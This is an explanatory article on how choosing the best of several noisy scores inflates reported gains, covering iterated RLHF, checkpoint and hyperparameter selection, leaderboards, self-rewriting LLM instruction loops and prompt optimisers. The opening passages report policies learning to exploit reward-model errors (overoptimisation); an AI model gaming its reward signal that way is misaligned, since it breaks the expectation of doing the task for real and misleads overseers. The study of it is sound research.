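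Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of new labels. If k rounds of new labels divide a distance d into equal parts, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. Without new labels, the gold score peaks at a distance where the gain is βd, so four rounds over the same distance would multiply the gain by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. New labels don't change the α term, so they don't reduce the part of the inflation that comes from ordinary noise.

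*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

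Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting policy training from the original model each round was reliable, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. In those cases, correcting the reward model was not enough, because the policy had already learned to exploit its old errors.

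## Choosing among checkpoints, runs and prompts

The people who run training compare candidates, even though a gradient step does not. They save copies of the model during training, called *checkpoints*, and keep the one that scores best on a validation set of held-out questions. They often choose random seeds, learning rates and prompts the same way. Each choice is an argmax over noisy scores, like best-of-n against a reward model, so the optimizer's curse applies in its original form whatever method produced the candidates.

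### Twenty equally good checkpoints

Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an engineer scores each one on 400 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 points. The highest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the highest-scoring checkpoint averages 74.3%, which is 4.3 points above its true accuracy. Choosing it does no harm because the checkpoints are equally accurate, but a plot of the scores would seem to show that the model peaked and then got worse.

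Inflation is usually smaller than this because the checkpoints answer the same questions and resemble each other, so they share much of the error. Only questions on which the checkpoints disagree can make one score higher than another. Two checkpoints with independent answers would disagree on 42% of questions. If the checkpoints instead disagree on only 10%, the part of the error specific to each checkpoint has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and inflation falls to 2.1 points.

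If the checkpoints differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score also brings a real gain. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent. The highest score is then 4.67 points above the checkpoints' average accuracy, but the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy is only 0.75 points above it, so the score is inflated by 3.92 points. Choosing without noise would have gained 1.87 points, so noise reduces the real gain by 1.12 points.

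Choosing the best random seed can mislead even if the scores are exact. If true accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 points better than a typical run. The chosen model really is better, but training again with a new seed will not, on average, reproduce the gain.

### Checkpoints and hyperparameters in practice

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) used 75 fine-tuning runs, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each, to measure how much choosing the best-scoring checkpoint exaggerates its accuracy. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other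 half, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

They also varied the size of a separate validation set in 60 runs on mathematics. Increasing it from 32 to about 310 examples raised the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy by 0.32 points. Even with the larger set, the chosen checkpoint was only 0.01 points better than the final one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave a model 0.70 points worse than the final one. Using the larger validation set barely helped, so noise was not the main problem. The loss measures how much probability a model gives to the reference answers, not how often it answers correctly.

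Very small validation sets can cause much larger inflation. In the reinforcement learning runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the checkpoints with the highest scores on 36 questions scored 7 to 11 points lower on 500 samples. The differences between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise.

Researchers have long known of the same problem with *hyperparameters*, settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reviews this history. Andrew Ng warned in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error. In 2010, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot showed on synthetic data that continued tuning can improve the validation score while true performance gets worse. Their evidence from real data was more limited.

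Schneider and colleagues reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs to see how often *overtuning* occurs. They define it as the amount by which the current best setting is worse on test data than an earlier best setting from the same search. Among runs where tuning measurably improved performance at some point, about 60% had no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a setting worse than the first or default one.

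### Reused test sets and leaderboards

A test set can become a selection set if people repeatedly use its scores to decide which model to submit or publish. But Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study of competitions on the website Kaggle that found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though participants had repeatedly scored models on the same public test set.

Selective publication inflates scores more directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes. A few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high.

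Some leaderboards use language models as judges, and adding judges reduces the inflation in the winner's score only if their errors differ. Arbuzov calculates an example with 20 equally good models, where each judge has lasting preferences for some models as well as fresh noise. With one judge, the winner's score is too high by 2.09 units on a log-odds scale. Ten judges reduce this error to 0.66 if their preferences are independent, but only to 1.07 if their preferences have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, the error stays at or above 0.89 however many judges are added.

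### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems now repeat this kind of selection automatically. They propose a change to themselves, score it on a small set of tasks, and keep it if the score improves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions while its parameters stay fixed:

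1. The model sees its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong.
2. It writes four new versions of the instruction.
3. The loop scores each version on a selection set, which stays the same throughout the run.
4. The best version replaces the current instruction if its score is higher. Hu and Tang call this *greedy* acceptance.

They ran each loop for 20 rounds and measured true accuracy on 600 other questions. The tasks were sorting questions by answer type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They wrote down their hypotheses before the main experiment, which had eight runs per setting. The table shows the results, in percentage points, of greedy acceptance for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

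| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no clear difference on the other tasks. In the Banking77 loops with 16 items, the average reported improvement was 12.5 points, although true accuracy had not improved at all.

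The inflation was large partly because most proposals made the instruction worse. In separate loops, Hu and Tang measured the true effect of every proposal. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped on TREC. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved the instruction, depending on the model and task.

Keeping only changes that score better inflates the reported gain, even with just one candidate. If a new instruction is truly worse than the current one by one standard error of the measured difference, it still scores higher 16% of the time. In those cases it appears better by 0.53 standard errors on average, so its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors.

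### Stricter acceptance rules

Hu and Tang tested three rules meant to reject lucky candidates. One accepted a change only if its improvement was statistically significant. Another chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third, a Bayesian rule, used the results of earlier runs to shrink the measured gains.

None of these rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and the two-halves rule ended 1.6 points below. On TREC, the significance test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one. It almost never accepted a change, because 16 items are too few for most real improvements to reach significance. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted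 two changes, compared with 22 under greedy acceptance.

The Bayesian rule helped with single decisions when each used newly drawn items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average, while the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. This advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because reusing the selection set already makes greedy acceptance more cautious.

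### Lock-in

Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 70% but gets 13 of the 16 selection items right, about two more than expected. A new instruction with a true accuracy of 75% needs at least 14 correct answers to replace it, and has only a 20% chance of getting them. If the current instruction had scored 11, the new one would have had a 63% chance of replacing it. This assumes that the new instruction does not benefit from the same luck.

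Hu and Tang call this effect *lock-in*. A candidate's measured gain is its score minus the current instruction's score, so a lucky score for the current instruction makes every later candidate look worse. Lock-in also blocks harmful changes. In the example, an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% would win 17% of the time against a score of 11, but only 2% against a score of 13.

The results fit this explanation. Hu and Tang's statistical model assumes new selection items at every decision. With 16 items, it predicted that changes accepted in the first round would look 9.0 points better than they were, and the actual figure was 9.1. For changes accepted after an earlier replacement, it predicted 9.7 points, but the actual figure was 5.2.

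The evidence is less clear on how many real improvements lock-in prevents. In loops with 256 selection items, 61% of candidates had a higher measured score than the current instruction in the first round, compared with 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share with higher accuracy on the 600 held-out questions fell less, from 50% to 16%, but most of the late improvements were too small to distinguish from zero.

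Drawing a new selection set every round prevents earlier luck from carrying over, but can make the result worse. When Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three runs, the loops accepted twice as many changes as when they reused the set, but the true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Unlike SGD, a loop that keeps only apparent improvements is affected mainly by favourable errors, so each new draw creates another chance of accepting a harmful change. If every proposed change were equally harmful, each accepted change would lower true accuracy even though its measured gain was positive.

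*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses the same effect as a safeguard when deciding whether to replace a chosen model with an updated version. Reusing the selection set makes a false upgrade less likely, because the chosen model's score there tends to be too high. It also saves computation, because that model's answers are already available. A budget of 256 new evaluations allows 256 comparisons on old questions but only 128 on new ones, because both models must answer each new question.

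Chen and Li prove that their test approves an update at most 5% of the time when the update is no better than the current model. The proof holds only if developers fix the update's training recipe before anyone sees the selection scores. The test also makes real improvements harder to confirm. In their two main experiments, it did not lead to clearly better models than a test on new questions with the same budget.

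### Prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang found the same inflation in two widely available tools for improving prompts. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to its failures and returns the version with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. The table compares the gain in validation score with the true gain, averaged over five runs. The GEPA results are after 2,250 evaluations.

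| Optimiser and task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's estimated gain on TREC was 26.5 points too high, but the resulting prompt was about as good as the one chosen with 256 items. Using fewer items per prompt let GEPA consider 91 prompts instead of 9, which seems to have made up for the less accurate choice.

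MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions with either set, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection noise. On TREC, the small set lowered the true gain by 5.6 points.

Selection noise does little harm when the candidates are nearly equal. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied 12 runs of four prompt optimisers on detecting toxic comments in six languages. They measured each prompt's accuracy in the language where it did worst, and checked whether the optimisers had discarded better prompts than the ones they returned.

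Marchenko and Somov used one half of the test data to choose the best prompt from each run, and the other half to compare it with the prompt the optimiser had returned. The chosen prompt's average advantage was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +1.1, so the optimisers' choices had hardly lowered scores. Choosing and comparing prompts on the same test data had made the best one look 2.1 points better on average, because picking the highest of several noisy scores is itself subject to the curse. The test covered only one task and one model.

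### Separate data for the final score

The simplest way to remove inflation is to score the chosen candidate on data that wasn't used to choose it. Hu and Tang tested this by scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items near the end of each run. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number needed to select candidates in a loop with 16 items. Rescoring removed the average bias of 10.8 points across all the acceptance rules and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as the average true gain, so measuring small improvements requires several hundred items.

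The final test data must stay separate. If developers see a disappointing score and try another checkpoint, the test set becomes part of the selection. However, Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which reserving an additional set for choosing hyperparameters made the final models worse.

If no unused data remain, researchers can still estimate the gain expected from luck alone. Marchenko and Somov repeatedly resample the test examples, subtract each prompt's observed gain so that none has a real advantage, and record the largest remaining gain. In one of their experiments, the best of 36 prompts raised the lowest accuracy across groups by 1.9 points, but luck alone would have raised it by 2.7 on average. In another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, while the gain expected from luck was 1.4, so the improvement was probably real.

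### Shrinkage and larger selection sets

Shrinkage corrects the reported score without new data. In the example of 20 checkpoints with different true accuracies, real differences account for 16% of the variance between scores. Multiplying the winner's apparent advantage of 4.67 points by 0.16 gives 0.75 points, its true advantage on average.

Shrinkage works less well in a loop that reuses its selection set. Hu and Tang estimated the shrinkage factor from the differences between candidates in each run. With 16 items, this reduced the average bias from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. Shrinkage removed too much of the gain on TREC and too little on the other tasks. The current instruction's luck affects every comparison in a round equally, so it can't be estimated from the differences between new candidates.

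A larger selection set reduces inflation and can also improve the choice. With 1,600 questions instead of 400, inflation in the same example falls from 3.92 points to 1.61, and the true gain from choosing rises from 0.75 points to 1.23. But scoring the checkpoints takes four times as many evaluations, which may leave less of the budget for finding better candidates.
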